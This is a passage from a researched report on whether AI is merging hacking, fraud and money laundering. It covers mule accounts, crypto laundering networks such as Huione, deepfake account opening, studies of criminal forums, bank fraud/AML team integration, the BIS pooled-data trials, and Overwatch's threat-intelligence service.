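Recorded Future found the same trick behind purchase scams, in which customers pay for goods that don't exist. The 1,800 accounts it tracked in early 2026 served 2,500 scam websites, and the operators used invented businesses to hide their identities. Some of these websites also steal card details. Of the scam merchants identified in 2025, the company linked more than 50, or under 2 percent, to cards on sale in criminal markets. The true share could be much higher because the link is hard to trace.

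Sham shops predate generative AI. In April 2011, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founders of three online poker companies and accused them of disguising gamblers' payments as purchases from hundreds of non-existent merchants that claimed to sell goods such as jewellery and golf balls. A language model can now write a bookshop's website in minutes, and some criminals surely use one for that. The operator also has to persuade an acquirer to open an account, which has always been a bigger obstacle than building the website. Recorded Future found scam merchants at more than 230 acquirers in over 40 countries. Repeated patterns in the registrations suggest that the operators have a reliable routine for getting accounts, though nobody has shown how much of it relies on AI.

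### Renting a way out

Most scams and card thefts eventually need a mule account. One account that receives ten large payments in a day will attract attention, so launderers spread the money over many accounts and move it on quickly. The same accounts can serve any crime whose proceeds arrive by bank transfer. In a joint operation against mules in November 2016, Europol and national police forces linked 95 percent of reported mule transactions to online crime, including phishing, malware attacks and romance scams. Banks had reported those transactions as suspicious, so the share among all mule accounts could be different. The figure is still fairly direct evidence that hackers and scammers were using the same kind of laundering six years before ChatGPT was released.

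Cryptocurrency has since given launderers a faster route. Its blockchain, a public ledger, shows every transfer between wallets but not who owns the wallets. Companies such as Chainalysis try to identify criminals' wallets and add up what passes through them. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion this way in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it through nearly 1,800 wallets. The total for 2020 was $10 billion, according to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* (2026).

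These estimates are rough. A Senate Banking Committee paper cites both the $16 billion and a figure from TRM, a rival company, which found that Chinese networks had processed over $100 billion. That is more than Chainalysis's total for all the world's crypto launderers. TRM may be counting everything the networks handle, including money that didn't come from crime, or it may recognise more of their wallets.

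Both companies would agree that the business has grown very fast, and the Chinese government's limit on how much money people may take out of the country is a good explanation that doesn't involve AI. Coinspeaker's *Chainalysis* reports that, according to experts, wealthy people trying to get around this limit supply much of the money the networks need. Suppose a factory owner wants a million dollars abroad, and a scammer in Cambodia has a million dollars in stolen cryptocurrency. The owner pays yuan to the network inside China and receives the cryptocurrency, while the scammer receives the yuan, less a fee, and no bank has to send money across a border. Security Boulevard's *Fast-Growing Chinese Crime Networks Launder 20% of Illicit Crypto* (2026) dates the start of these networks to 2020, during the pandemic.

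Asia Times reproduces Chainalysis's list of six services offered by vendors who advertise in Chinese on Telegram. Some vendors supply money mules, some run gambling platforms, and others act as informal currency dealers. "Black U" vendors sell cryptocurrency with a known criminal history at a discount.

A scammer who hands a million dollars to a stranger can't sue if the stranger keeps it. Guarantee marketplaces solve this by holding the money in escrow until both sides have done what they promised. The best known was Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang Guarantee, which belonged to the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) set out its case against the conglomerate in *Imposition of Special Measure regarding Huione Group* (2025). Merchants on the marketplace sold money laundering services and the technology for running scams.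 Some also sold electric batons and shackles, which scam compounds used on their captive workers. Huione Group also had a payment company and a cryptocurrency exchange, and it issued its own digital dollar, which it advertised as impossible to freeze.

FinCEN traced to Huione at least $37.6 million in cryptocurrency stolen by North Korean hackers, nearly all of it from a single attack on the Japanese exchange DMM in May 2024. It also traced at least $36 million from cryptocurrency investment scams since August 2021, and about $300 million from other online scams. Huione thus laundered money for both state hackers and romance scammers, who had no other known connection.

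This is probably the clearest public evidence that overlap extends to laundering. But hackers supplied only about a tenth of the money that FinCEN assigned to particular crimes. That money was less than a tenth of the roughly $4 billion in illicit proceeds that US officials believe Huione laundered, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025). FinCEN didn't specify there which crimes produced the rest.

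Some of the arrangements relied on personal contact. Between 2022 and 2024, a North Korean with close ties to the country's main foreign intelligence agency worked with officials at Huione's payment company to move money, and regularly met at least one of them in person. Telegram closed Huione's channels in May 2025, and a rule barring US banks from keeping accounts for Huione took effect that November. In June 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed extending the ban to the company H-Pay Service and any "successor entity" because it thought the group was trying to continue under other names.

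### A scam business that did its own laundering

Huione sold laundering services to other people's criminal businesses, whereas US prosecutors say that Prince Group, another Cambodian conglomerate, ran scams and laundered the proceeds itself. In October 2025 they charged its founder, Chen Zhi, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They also asked a court to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. Money Laundering News (2025) summarises the Treasury's view that Chen, the holding company and its main commercial interests served a single criminal enterprise.

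The indictment traces the money unusually far. Workers in guarded compounds, many held against their will, befriended people online and recommended investments. Two facilities held 1,250 phones that controlled about 76,000 social media accounts. Victims in the United States who agreed to invest received details of a bank account belonging to a shell company (a company with no real business) in Brooklyn or Queens. Between May 2021 and August 2022, the group's helpers in New York took more than $18 million from over 250 victims this way and sent it back to one of the compounds through other accounts and cryptocurrency.

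The prosecutors allege that launderers repeatedly split large sums among dozens of wallets and then recombined them, which makes the money slower to trace. They also allege that the group spent criminal money on cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn newly issued bitcoin by processing transactions. This bitcoin has no earlier owner and so no criminal history. An American court may never test these accusations, since AsiaNews (2026) reports that Cambodia extradited Chen to China.

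If the charges are true, one organisation combined deception with laundering on an enormous scale. It had little need to hack anyone because its victims sent the money themselves. The New York part of the scheme ended three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The same chain in 2016

A criminal network from the same period as Europol's mule operation combined fraud, hacking and money laundering. Its malware, GozNym, infected more than 41,000 computers, mostly at businesses, and captured their online banking passwords. The network tried to steal about $100 million. When Europol and American prosecutors announced charges in May 2019, they said its leader had recruited specialists on Russian-language forums. One developed the malware, another disguised it from antivirus programs, and others sent the emails that spread it. Some members broke into victims' bank accounts and transferred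 money out, and others supplied the accounts that received it.

Criminals without their own launderer could hire one. A group called QQAAZZ advertised its bank accounts to cybercriminals on the same kind of forum, and the operators of GozNym were among its customers. Its members used real and forged Polish and Bulgarian identity documents to register dozens of shell companies, then opened hundreds of accounts in the companies' names. QQAAZZ kept up to half of the money it laundered. In the earlier formula for the profit on an attempt, a fee like this is part of k, the cost of everything that follows the theft, and it is far larger than any plausible saving on computing.

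Criminals were therefore combining hacking, fraud and laundering in an organised trade at least six years before they had useful chatbots. Official bodies now describe a similar arrangement. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, reported in November 2023 that fraud syndicates often consist of specialised sub-groups, including some that launder money. The United Nations crime research institute UNICRI (2026) finds that syndicates behind scam centres increasingly sell fraud tools, laundering and recruitment to one another.

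The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) goes further and says the crimes have only recently come together. The launch announcement for its July 2026 assessment of South-East Asia, carried in FCCT's *A new perspective on the criminal ecosystem in Southeast Asia* (2026), describes criminal markets that once worked in isolation and have "now converged into a single, resilient, and globally connected ecosystem". UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, compared the result to corporate franchising, with specialised departments for laundering, trafficking and data, McPherson reported for Reuters.

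That sounds a lot like the merger claim, and UNODC isn't selling fraud software. But the change is probably less sudden than UNODC's announcement suggests. UNODC was already writing about a "criminal service economy" in 2024, and Scoop's *ASEAN, China, And UNODC Agree To A Plan Of Action* shows that it had linked forced scam work to casinos, large-scale laundering and cybercrime the year before. UNODC also organised its 2019 assessment by criminal market, but designed the 2026 edition to examine the connections between markets. Some of the contrast between the two must come from this difference, because a study organised by market is less likely to find connections than one designed to look for them.

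The ecosystem UNODC describes also includes drug trafficking, wildlife trafficking and people-smuggling. UNODC uses "converged" both for groups that have merged and for groups that only share suppliers. The difference matters to a bank because arresting the leaders of a single gang that does everything, or detecting one of its crimes, may stop the rest. When hundreds of gangs share a launderer, catching one gang changes little, but closing the launderer's accounts disrupts all of them.

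### Invented customers

AI could change laundering most when someone opens an account. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges now let customers do this from a phone. The applicant photographs an identity document, then takes a selfie or a short video, and software checks that the face is live and matches the document. A criminal can forge the document with an image generator and use a program to replace the phone's camera feed with a deepfake, a synthetic video of the person on the document.

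Unlike a human mule, an invented customer doesn't have to be paid, can't run off with the money and can't inform the police. If invented customers were cheap and reliable, k would fall and one person could control a whole network of accounts. This is the most plausible way for AI to let the people who commit hacking and fraud do the laundering too.

There is some evidence that it has begun. FinCEN warned banks about deepfakes in November 2024, after their reports of suspected cases began increasing in 2023. Its analysts found that criminals had opened accounts with false identities that the banks suspected were made with generative AI, and had used those accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including online scams and card fraud. This connects AI directly to laundering, which none of the seized servers did. But the banks only suspected that AI was used, and a bank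 that discovers a forged passport usually can't tell what software made it. FinCEN also didn't say how many such accounts there were.

In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a more specific case, in which criminals used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. They used deepfakes to get past facial recognition at least 20 times. The loan applications were fraudulent, but police didn't say whether anyone laundered money through the accounts.

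In the same month, reporters at 404 Media passed the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange with a realistic photograph of a false document, which they bought for $15 from a website called OnlyFake. The site claimed to use neural networks, but ordinary image templates might have produced much the same picture, and QQAAZZ had opened its hundreds of accounts without using neural networks or templates.

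Official statements about AI and laundering are often much vaguer than these cases. When UNODC published its 2024 study of fraud and underground banking, its then regional representative said that criminals were "leveraging technological advances" to produce larger frauds and more laundering (UNODC, 2024). That phrase could cover anything from deepfakes to Telegram. In its account of the 2026 assessment, published by Fortune (2026), AP wrote that criminals use "new technologies" to launder money and artificial intelligence to steal it. OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* says the assessment documents generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, which are also mainly used to steal money rather than launder it.

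Some of the places that sell laundering services also sell AI tools. *Asian scam operations worth €35 billion spreading across the world, UN warns* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that UNODC listed AI and deepfakes alongside laundering networks, malware and stolen data as the basis of a growing crime-as-a-service trade. Some AI sellers take cryptocurrency, which lets Chainalysis see which scammers have paid them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that scam operations that had paid these sellers took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others.

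AI may not explain why scams that bought it were four and a half times as profitable, since large operations can more easily afford AI and may have been making more money before they bought it. According to Investment Executive, the comparison also covers only known scammers and identifies AI use only through traceable payments. An operation that paid for a chatbot by credit card would therefore count as not using AI. Chainalysis could better estimate AI's effect by comparing the same operations' takings before and after they first bought it.

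### What offenders tell one another

Criminals also discuss their work on open forums. Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts for words connected with AI. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

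They found much interest in AI but little success with it. Sellers had advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but buyers complained about them. People who said they had developed one of the best-known admitted that it was no better than an unrestricted ChatGPT. Beginners got more use from ready-made scripts. Experienced programmers saved some time on routine code, often for their legal jobs. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw. Hughes and colleagues do report real use in spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, all of which already relied heavily on automation.

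On laundering, the study found some talk of using deepfakes to verify accounts but no market for AI services that handle cash-out. The researchers argue that if such methods worked well, guides and services would have appeared on the forums by now, as they did for earlier techniques. That is a reasonable inference about amateurs, but a professional launderer with a working method has good reason to keep it secret.

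The researchers sampled forum threads at random and also had a language model pick out threads about coding with AI. The threads it chose were longer and more interesting, but on their own they would have given what the paper calls a "wholly misleading" picture, because most forum members were doing something else. Security companies' reports select for AI in much the same way, so the cases they publish may mislead readers too.

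Earlier studies of this kind were smaller. One analysed 160 threads and also found that criminals mostly tried to adapt mainstream chatbots. Another, from 2023, examined 212 services that sold access to unrestricted models and traced them to only eight underlying systems. A third found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and abusive internet addresses increased after ChatGPT's release, but fraud losses were already rising fast.

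Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. From January, large numbers of forum members took up Claude for programming, though mainly to write the ordinary code that any online business needs. Novices still struggled. Members commonly announced finished AI-assisted software and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, and some were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. If AI had made cashing out easy, such complaints should have become rarer.

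The study covers forums that anyone can join, and its search terms were English words and the names of AI products, so it would miss most of what Chinese-speaking launderers offer on Telegram. Its coverage also ends in the month when the operator in Gambit's case began breaking into shops with AI agents, so its finding that AI had barely changed hacking predates the best evidence to the contrary. Nobody has published a comparable study of the forums since.

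## Whether joining up the defences works

Hackers, fraudsters and launderers who trade with one another leave traces with different teams in a bank. Combining those traces should catch more of them, but hardly anyone has measured whether it does. The best trials tested pooling payment data between banks rather than merging teams within one bank, and they used artificial data.

### Why banks separate the work

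A fraud team has a second or less to stop a payment, and its managers judge it by how much money the bank loses and how many honest customers it annoys. An anti-money-laundering team usually looks at payments after they have gone through, and must document its reasoning well enough to satisfy a regulator. Beaumier and Reese (2026), in *Where fraud meets compliance*, a paper from the consultancy Protiviti, add that a laundering investigator needs a long history of the customer and the people she pays, whereas a fraud analyst wants to know which device she is using and where it is. Security staff mostly monitor computers rather than customers.

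The legal deadlines differ too. A US bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator about a serious computer incident, but usually 30 days to report a suspicious customer.

Regulators also expect compliance staff to be independent of the business they check. Fraud teams usually belong to that business, so a merger could leave people checking their own work. Beaumier and Reese, who favour integration, suspect that some managers cite such reasons to keep control of their teams. That is probably true in some cases, but fraud and compliance teams do work at different speeds. A fraud analyst who had to write up every blocked payment to the compliance team's standard would block far fewer.

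### One hacked account

An invented case shows how keeping the teams apart can do harm. A thief tries thousands of stolen passwords on a bank's website, and six of them work. The thief logs in to one of the six accounts, which belongs to a retired teacher, adds a new payee and sends $4,800 to a mule account at the same bank. From there, $4,700 goes to a cryptocurrency exchange.

| Team | What it sees | When it looks | What it does |
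|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Thousands of failed logins and six successful ones | Within minutes | Blocks the source and lists the six accounts for checking that afternoon |
| Fraud | A customer with the right password pays a new payee less than her daily limit | Within a second | Lets the payment through |
| Anti-money-laundering | A three-week-old account receives $4,800 and sends nearly all of it on | Overnight | Adds an alert to a queue of several hundred |

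Each team behaves reasonably, given what it knows. If the fraud system had had access to the security team's list, it would have held the payment. According to the bank's login records, the device that logged in to the teacher's account had also opened the mule account three weeks earlier, a link that no team would look for alone. One person therefore controls both, and a search for other accounts opened from that device might find more mule accounts before anyone uses them.

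If the mule account had been at another bank, the fraud team could still have stopped the payment, but nobody at the teacher's bank could have seen which device opened the account. Neither connection requires a merger. The fraud system needs a list of six account numbers within minutes.

### An old proposal

In October 2016, the US Treasury's FinCEN advised banks to have their anti-money-laundering, fraud and security staff share what they knew about cyberattacks, and to include technical details such as internet addresses in their suspicious activity reports. Some banks and insurers had tried to go further in the early 2000s by integrating fraud and anti-money-laundering work, a combination the industry calls FRAML. Those attempts frequently failed, according to Beaumier and Reese.

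Two consultancies took up the idea, PwC in *Building a united front on financial crimes* (2018) and KPMG in *Battling economic crime — and winning together* (2020). So did ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, in *A Unified Response to Cyberattacks, Fraud and Financial Crime*.

The argument closest to Bisen's is in *Financial crime and fraud in the age of cybersecurity*, which Hasham, Joshi and Mikkelsen (2019) wrote for McKinsey. Their main example is Carbanak, a series of thefts from banks that began in 2013 and totalled more than $1 billion. The gang emailed malware to bank employees, then watched the screens of the staff who ran the cash-transfer systems until it could imitate them. It might raise an account's balance from $1,000 to $10,000 and transfer out the extra $9,000, leaving the owner's money untouched. It also programmed cash machines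 to pay out to waiting accomplices, and moved the stolen money on by wire transfer. Hasham and colleagues concluded that "meaningful distinctions among cyberattacks, fraud, and financial crime are disappearing". Bisen said much the same seven years later but attributed the change to AI, which the Carbanak gang had not used.

Consultancies earn fees by reorganising banks, so they have a financial interest in recommending it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sells nothing, also urges countries to build anti-fraud work into their anti-money-laundering systems, according to The Tribune's *FATF warns of rising cyber-enabled fraud and widening money laundering, terrorist financing*.

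The advice covers several arrangements. In the loosest that Hasham and colleagues describe, the three units cooperate but keep their own methods and managers. In a closer one, security and fraud staff follow common rules, such as how to check a customer's identity, but still report separately. A full merger puts everyone in one unit with one view of each customer. Hasham and colleagues found that many banks were aiming for the middle arrangement and would add anti-money-laundering work later, if at all.

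### Plans and practice

Banks have been planning for years to integrate their fraud and compliance work. Ovum, a research firm that later became part of Omdia, surveyed more than 100 retail banks for FICO, which sells fraud-detection software. Sixty percent had strategic plans to integrate the two functions further, according to The Paypers' *UK banks take an accelerated approach to merge fraud, financial crime operations*. Omdia (2021) later interviewed executives at 110 banks, again for FICO. Sixty-nine percent planned to integrate the functions or share resources between them, and half said they would do it within three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#COVID19 Fraud Surge Threatens to Overwhelm Banks*.

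Those three years ended around 2024. In October 2026, two days after Fortune reported Overwatch's funding, another software seller, SAS, published a survey by the research firm Datos Insights of 165 fraud and anti-money-laundering executives in 21 countries. According to SAS's *Banks are connecting fraud and AML defenses but still missing links* (2026), 71 percent of institutions were joining up their detection technology, but only 13 percent were doing the same for governance, policies and organisational structure. One percent, or about two of the 165, shared data, models, infrastructure and governance across both functions.

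Seventy-three percent of institutions said their fraud and anti-money-laundering teams often or always shared data during an active investigation, but only 17 percent said they did so for automated monitoring. The retired teacher's bank would therefore probably connect the evidence only after she complained, not while the thief was still logged in.

Other surveys suggest far more integration. BriefGlance's *Fraud Teams Expand Despite AI Adoption as Complexity Outpaces Automation* reports that 47 percent of firms in a survey by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, said they had fully integrated their fraud and anti-money-laundering systems. SecurityBrief UK's *AI now default tool in fraud & AML, says SEON report* (2026) notes that the 1,010 respondents included people from retail and gaming companies. A young payments firm may have bought one system for both jobs at the start. Respondents may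 also have meant different things by "fully integrated", whereas the 1 percent in the Datos survey had to meet a much stricter test.

Security and fraud work may already overlap more in individual jobs. In a survey by ThreatMark, which sells software that spots unusual customer behaviour, 81 percent of fraud professionals also had cybersecurity responsibilities, according to Help Net Security's *Banks look for fraud signals in customer behavior* (2026).

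The evidence that integration works is weaker. Celent (2025) surveyed 30 people at mid-sized American banks and credit unions for Hawk, another vendor. Over 90 percent of the institutions had begun to consolidate or planned to, and those already consolidating reported savings of more than $5 million, according to American Banker's *Fraud AML why more financial institutions are combining forces*. Nobody compared them with similar banks that kept their teams apart. The savings also don't show that integration stops more fraud, because a bank can save $5 million by cancelling duplicate software and cutting staff.

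### Trials on artificial payments

The best-documented trials of pooling data between banks come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In *Project Aurora* (2023), researchers generated artificial payments and planted laundering schemes among them. The data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, according to *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers compared what software could find using payments from one institution, one country or all six countries.

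BIS summarises the result as up to three times as much laundering detected, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. The gain in detection came from both better software and pooled data. The baseline, a set of fixed rules like those many banks use, caught at most 25 percent of the launderers when applied to a single institution's data. Machine-learning models applied to the same data caught more than twice as many. With data pooled across borders, the best model caught about 80 percent. Better software therefore at least doubled the detection rate, and pooling raised it by at most about another 60 percent.

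Pooling did more to reduce false alarms. For every 100 that the old rules raised, machine learning within one institution left about 60, and machine learning on a whole country's payments left about 25. The researchers made the models' task somewhat easier by assuming that launderers' methods stay the same over time, but real launderers change their methods when banks begin to catch them.

BIS and the Bank of England ran a more demanding test in *Project Hertha*. They simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts, eight banks and 308 million transactions. They added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, and kept three of the types out of the training data to represent new methods. They used the same kind of machine-learning model with and without pooling, and every version flagged 1 percent of accounts, so the difference between the results comes from the pooling.

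Banks working alone found 44 percent of the illicit accounts. The payment system's operator, which saw payments between all the banks but knew little about the customers, found 39 percent. When the banks fed the operator's risk scores into their own models, they found 49 percent. For the new methods, the rate rose from 33 to 41 percent. These gains are useful, though far smaller than the threefold improvement in Aurora's headline. Pooling helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks.

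Upgrading the software was again a strong alternative to pooling. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, a newer type of model raised a lone bank's score on the new methods from 0.13 to 0.19. Pooling with the older model gave a score of only 0.15, and pooling with the newer model gave 0.24.

Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested federated learning, a way to train a shared model on many banks' data without collecting it in one place. Google Cloud, a partner in the trial, explains that each bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Thirteen financial institutions took part, using ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift's announcement doesn't include the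 underlying rates, so the improvement could be from 5 percent to 10 or from 40 to 80. Swift planned to use real transactions in a second phase.

*Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, describes how the law and customers' privacy limit what banks can share. This is partly why researchers use artificial data. With such data, they know every guilty account, whereas a real bank never learns about most of the launderers it missed. But the researchers also decide how the launderers behave, so pooling will look good if they plant many schemes that cross from bank to bank and won't if they plant few.

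Banks have long pooled some real data. In 2004 the British data company Jaywing brought major banks together to share records of fraudulent applications for products such as loans and accounts. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) credits the scheme with effective detection models, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much money it saved. The paper also points out that when one bank strengthens its defences, criminals move to firms with weaker ones. A bank could therefore merge its teams, see its own fraud fall and call the merger a success while the total amount of fraud stayed the same. Sharing data between firms leaves criminals with fewer weakly defended firms to target.

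National schemes offer evidence about real losses, but it is hard to interpret. Australia opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023 to share information among government, banks and telephone companies. Reported scam losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. The centre probably accounts for only part of the fall, because losses were already falling before 2024, its first full year, and banks and telephone companies were introducing their own protections at the same time.

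Better studies should be possible, because such partnerships are now common. FATF reports that more than 75 percent of the countries that answered its questions have partnerships in which public bodies and private firms share general warnings, and that 55 to 66 percent have partnerships that share details of cases. Comparing losses in countries that began sharing at different times would help separate the effect of sharing from other changes.

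All these trials and schemes pool information across organisations. None compared merged teams with separate ones inside the same bank, and the BIS trials used only payment and account records, not the stolen passwords or traces of malware that a security team could contribute. They give banks a reason to exchange data with one another, but they don't show whether a bank's fraud analysts would do better in the same unit as its security staff. A large bank could test this by connecting the teams in half its regions for a year and comparing losses there with losses in the rest.

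### The case against merging

The main legal objection concerns confidentiality. A US bank that reports a customer for suspicious activity must not tell the customer. Fraud analysts phone customers all day, and the more of them know about such reports, the more likely one is to reveal a report by accident. But the confidentiality rule covers the report, not the payments behind it. A bank can show an analyst that an account passes on everything it receives within an hour without revealing that anyone has reported it. US law also lets banks that notify FinCEN share information about suspected laundering with one another, as long as they leave out the reports themselves. BIS still lists tipping off suspects among the problems that anyone building a system like Hertha's would have to solve.

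Pooling also exposes honest customers' payments to more people, and a single store of many banks' records would attract hackers. Aurora's researchers had hoped to analyse fully encrypted payments, but the encrypted data proved too large to handle. They settled for encrypting account identifiers and adding random noise to the payment records, which can make detection less accurate. In their test, Hertha's researchers protected privacy by showing the payment operator only the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. The operator's scores still helped the banks, so banks could probably get some of the benefit of pooling without sharing names.

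False alarms do more harm when banks share them. BIS cites reports that up to 95 percent of alerts in many banks' systems are false. An honest customer has a bad month if one bank closes her account, but if that bank passes its suspicion to every other bank, she may be unable to get paid or rent a flat. Banks already practise de-risking, dropping whole groups of customers to reduce their own risk. In *Raid, relocate, repeat*, Kapale, a financial crime officer at Bank of China, writes that blanket warnings about countries such as Cambodia encourage de-risking.

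Supporters of pooling can answer that Aurora's models raised fewer false alarms when they had more data. The share of false alarms also depends on how many accounts a system flags. When Hertha's payment operator flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5 percent of the flags were wrong, but 73 percent were wrong when it flagged enough to catch 51 percent of the illicit accounts. Hertha's design lets each bank decide whether to investigate a flag. That is a sensible safeguard, but a real bank that fears a fine may find it easier to close the account, and the customer would need a way to challenge the flag.

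Mistakes can also spread through the software. A system like Hertha's learns from the banks' reports of which flagged accounts turned out to be criminal. If a bank closes an account as a precaution but records it as a confirmed case, the model learns to flag similar customers at every bank. Recording the reason for each closure would limit the damage, as would treating a shared score as one piece of evidence among several. Hertha's results give a practical reason not to rely on shared scores alone, since a bank that used only the operator's scores would have found 39 percent of illicit accounts when it could have found 44 percent with its own.

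Many specialists worry that a merger would turn them into generalists. Finextra's *How AML and fraud teams are collaborating to lower risk* reports that two-thirds of Celent's 30 respondents disliked the term FRAML because they thought it oversimplified the work. Beaumier and Reese regard the demand for different skills as part of an outdated mindset, but many of their proposals would work without retraining anybody. Investigators can write in a shared case file and still specialise. A full merger is harder to defend, at least until a bank shows that it stops more crime than a good shared file does.

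### From overlap to joint defence

The kind of overlap affects who needs to share information with whom. A gang like Carbanak leaves evidence with all three teams at the bank it robs, so joint work inside that bank could stop it much sooner. When separate specialists trade with one another, as in the shoe-shop theft, the evidence is scattered among several companies, and merging one bank's teams would achieve less than quickly passing a list of stolen cards or suspect accounts to the right firm. Most public evidence of overlap involves separate specialists, so it supports sharing between firms more strongly than it supports Bisen's advice that companies stop treating cyberattacks and fraud separately.

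Banks generally have a stronger case for linking fraud with anti-money-laundering work than for linking either with security. Most scams need a mule account but no hacking, so the security team may have nothing to add when a customer logs in herself and sends her savings to a fake investment firm. Fifty-five percent of the institutions in ThreatMark's survey said most of their fraud involved this sort of manipulation. Security staff can help more against account takeovers like the teacher's, and against card theft if they can learn which shops criminals have hacked.

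The case for sharing doesn't depend on AI, since FinCEN recommended it six years before ChatGPT came out. Automatic sharing would become necessary if AI agents began emptying accounts faster than one team could telephone another. But instant payments already make speed important. Money can leave a mule account within minutes, while many banks still check for laundering overnight, as SAS points out. That delay helps a thief with a stolen password as much as one with an AI agent.

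## What is known about Overwatch's product and others like it

Overwatch sells warnings similar to the one that would have helped in the shoe-shop theft. Its AI agents look outside the bank for stolen cards, leaked passwords and criminal plans, and report what they find to the bank. The company has described how this works, but there are no public figures for how often its alerts are right or how much fraud they prevent. No independent test of the product appears to have been published. The best guide to its likely performance is research on similar services and on language models that do the same kind of reading.

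### From a Telegram post to an alert

Nearly all public descriptions of the product come from Overwatch itself or from resellers and directories that repeat its wording. The product uses open-source intelligence, which is information that an outsider can collect without breaking into anything. This includes news, social media and the dark web, whose sites can be reached only with special software.

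G2, a marketplace for business software, says Overwatch monitors more than 300,000 sources, from dark-web channels to social media. ToolMage, a directory of AI tools, gives the same number for deep and dark web channels alone, and separately lists more than ten social media platforms and thousands of newly registered domains. The figure is almost certainly the company's own and is of little use for comparing products. Extruct AI, an automated profile of the company, lists one competitor with 225 sources and another with 500. Overwatch is unlikely to cover a thousand times as much material as they do. It probably counts each Telegram channel as a source, while a competitor counts Telegram once.

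Criminals who plan to impersonate a bank often register a lookalike web address first, so new domains are worth watching. GovEvents' *AI Agents for OSINT, Fraud, and Threat Intelligence*, a notice for an Overwatch webinar, lists phishing domains, newly found software flaws and new criminal methods among the agents' targets.

Overwatch then has to discard nearly everything. Perumal told Google that it uses AI to find the few items that pose a risk to customers, then uses more AI to tailor them to each customer. An older tool that searches for a bank's name will return every complaint about the bank's app. A language model can usually distinguish a complaint from a plan to rob the bank. Overwatch also uses vector databases, which store passages as lists of numbers so that a search can match meaning as well as exact words. This helps when a seller offers stolen cards under a slang name. The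 system Perumal described was first tried with Google's PaLM models, which are long out of date, so the present version must differ a good deal.

Carahsoft, which resells software to American government agencies, lists Overwatch's products in *Overwatch Data Solutions for the Public Sector*. They cover subjects ranging from hacking, fraud and financial crime to supply chains and hostile public narratives. On a second page, Carahsoft says customers receive only alerts that concern their own organisation, sector, suppliers, technology or locations. Each alert should explain the event and who is behind it, with any relevant images, and include technical traces, such as internet addresses, that security staff can look for in their own systems. Customers can automate some of the follow-up, such as checking whether a stolen password still works.

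People do some of the work. Extruct AI mentions human review but doesn't say whether a person checks every alert or only the doubtful ones. *Launch HN Overwatch YC S22 OSINT platform for cyber and fraud risk*, Best of AI's summary of the founders' post on the forum Hacker News, says that Overwatch can also help a customer's analysts with "human intelligence investigations and dark web acquisition". That presumably means talking to criminals under a false identity and buying samples of what they sell. But the company has only 14 employees, some of whom must write software or sell it, so its staff can read only a tiny part of what the agents collect.

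For a small bank, the useful output may simply be alerts about compromised card and cheque numbers, which is how The NewsLINK Group (2026) describes the service. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring criminal channels to fight check fraud* describes a case in which such an alert could have helped. Two criminals stole high-value business cheques from the mail and sold them through a messaging channel, and the buyers made and cashed counterfeit copies. Anyone who saw the cheques on sale could have warned the bank before the first copy reached a teller. The case involved no hacking, and AI would have been useful only for spotting the advertisement.

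### Outside the bank's own records

Overwatch's agents couldn't have seen the one-dollar test charges in the shoe-shop theft or the money passing through the mule account, because those appear only in private payment records. An alert that the retired teacher's password was for sale could have led her bank to reset it, but only the bank's records could connect the thief's device with the mule account.

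The product therefore supports joint defence in a limited way, by giving the security and fraud teams a shared source of warnings. It doesn't combine what those teams already know, and the trials of pooled payment data tested something quite different. Even if Overwatch's alerts were excellent and well worth buying, they would give a bank little more reason to merge its departments.

Of the three crimes, money laundering is the hardest to detect by monitoring from outside. In its Y Combinator listing (2026), the company says that its agents also carry out risk reviews at scale to detect fraud and financial crime, which is the closest it comes to addressing laundering. These reviews could include checking whether a merchant's website belongs to a real business, which would fit Bisen's stories about bookshops and computer repairers. Such a check might well catch a fake bookshop, but tracing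 the gamblers' money would still require the payment records.

The product also cannot show that AI is causing the crimes to merge, because a card number for sale looks the same whether an AI agent or a person stole it.

### Little overlap and late warnings

Academic researchers have rarely been able to examine commercial threat intelligence because it is expensive and vendors restrict access. The best study is *A different cup of TI?* (2020), in which Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two leading vendors' technical indicators, which are the addresses, domains and files that a customer can block or search for. Hardly any indicators appeared in both vendors' data, and the overlap with four large free feeds was equally small.

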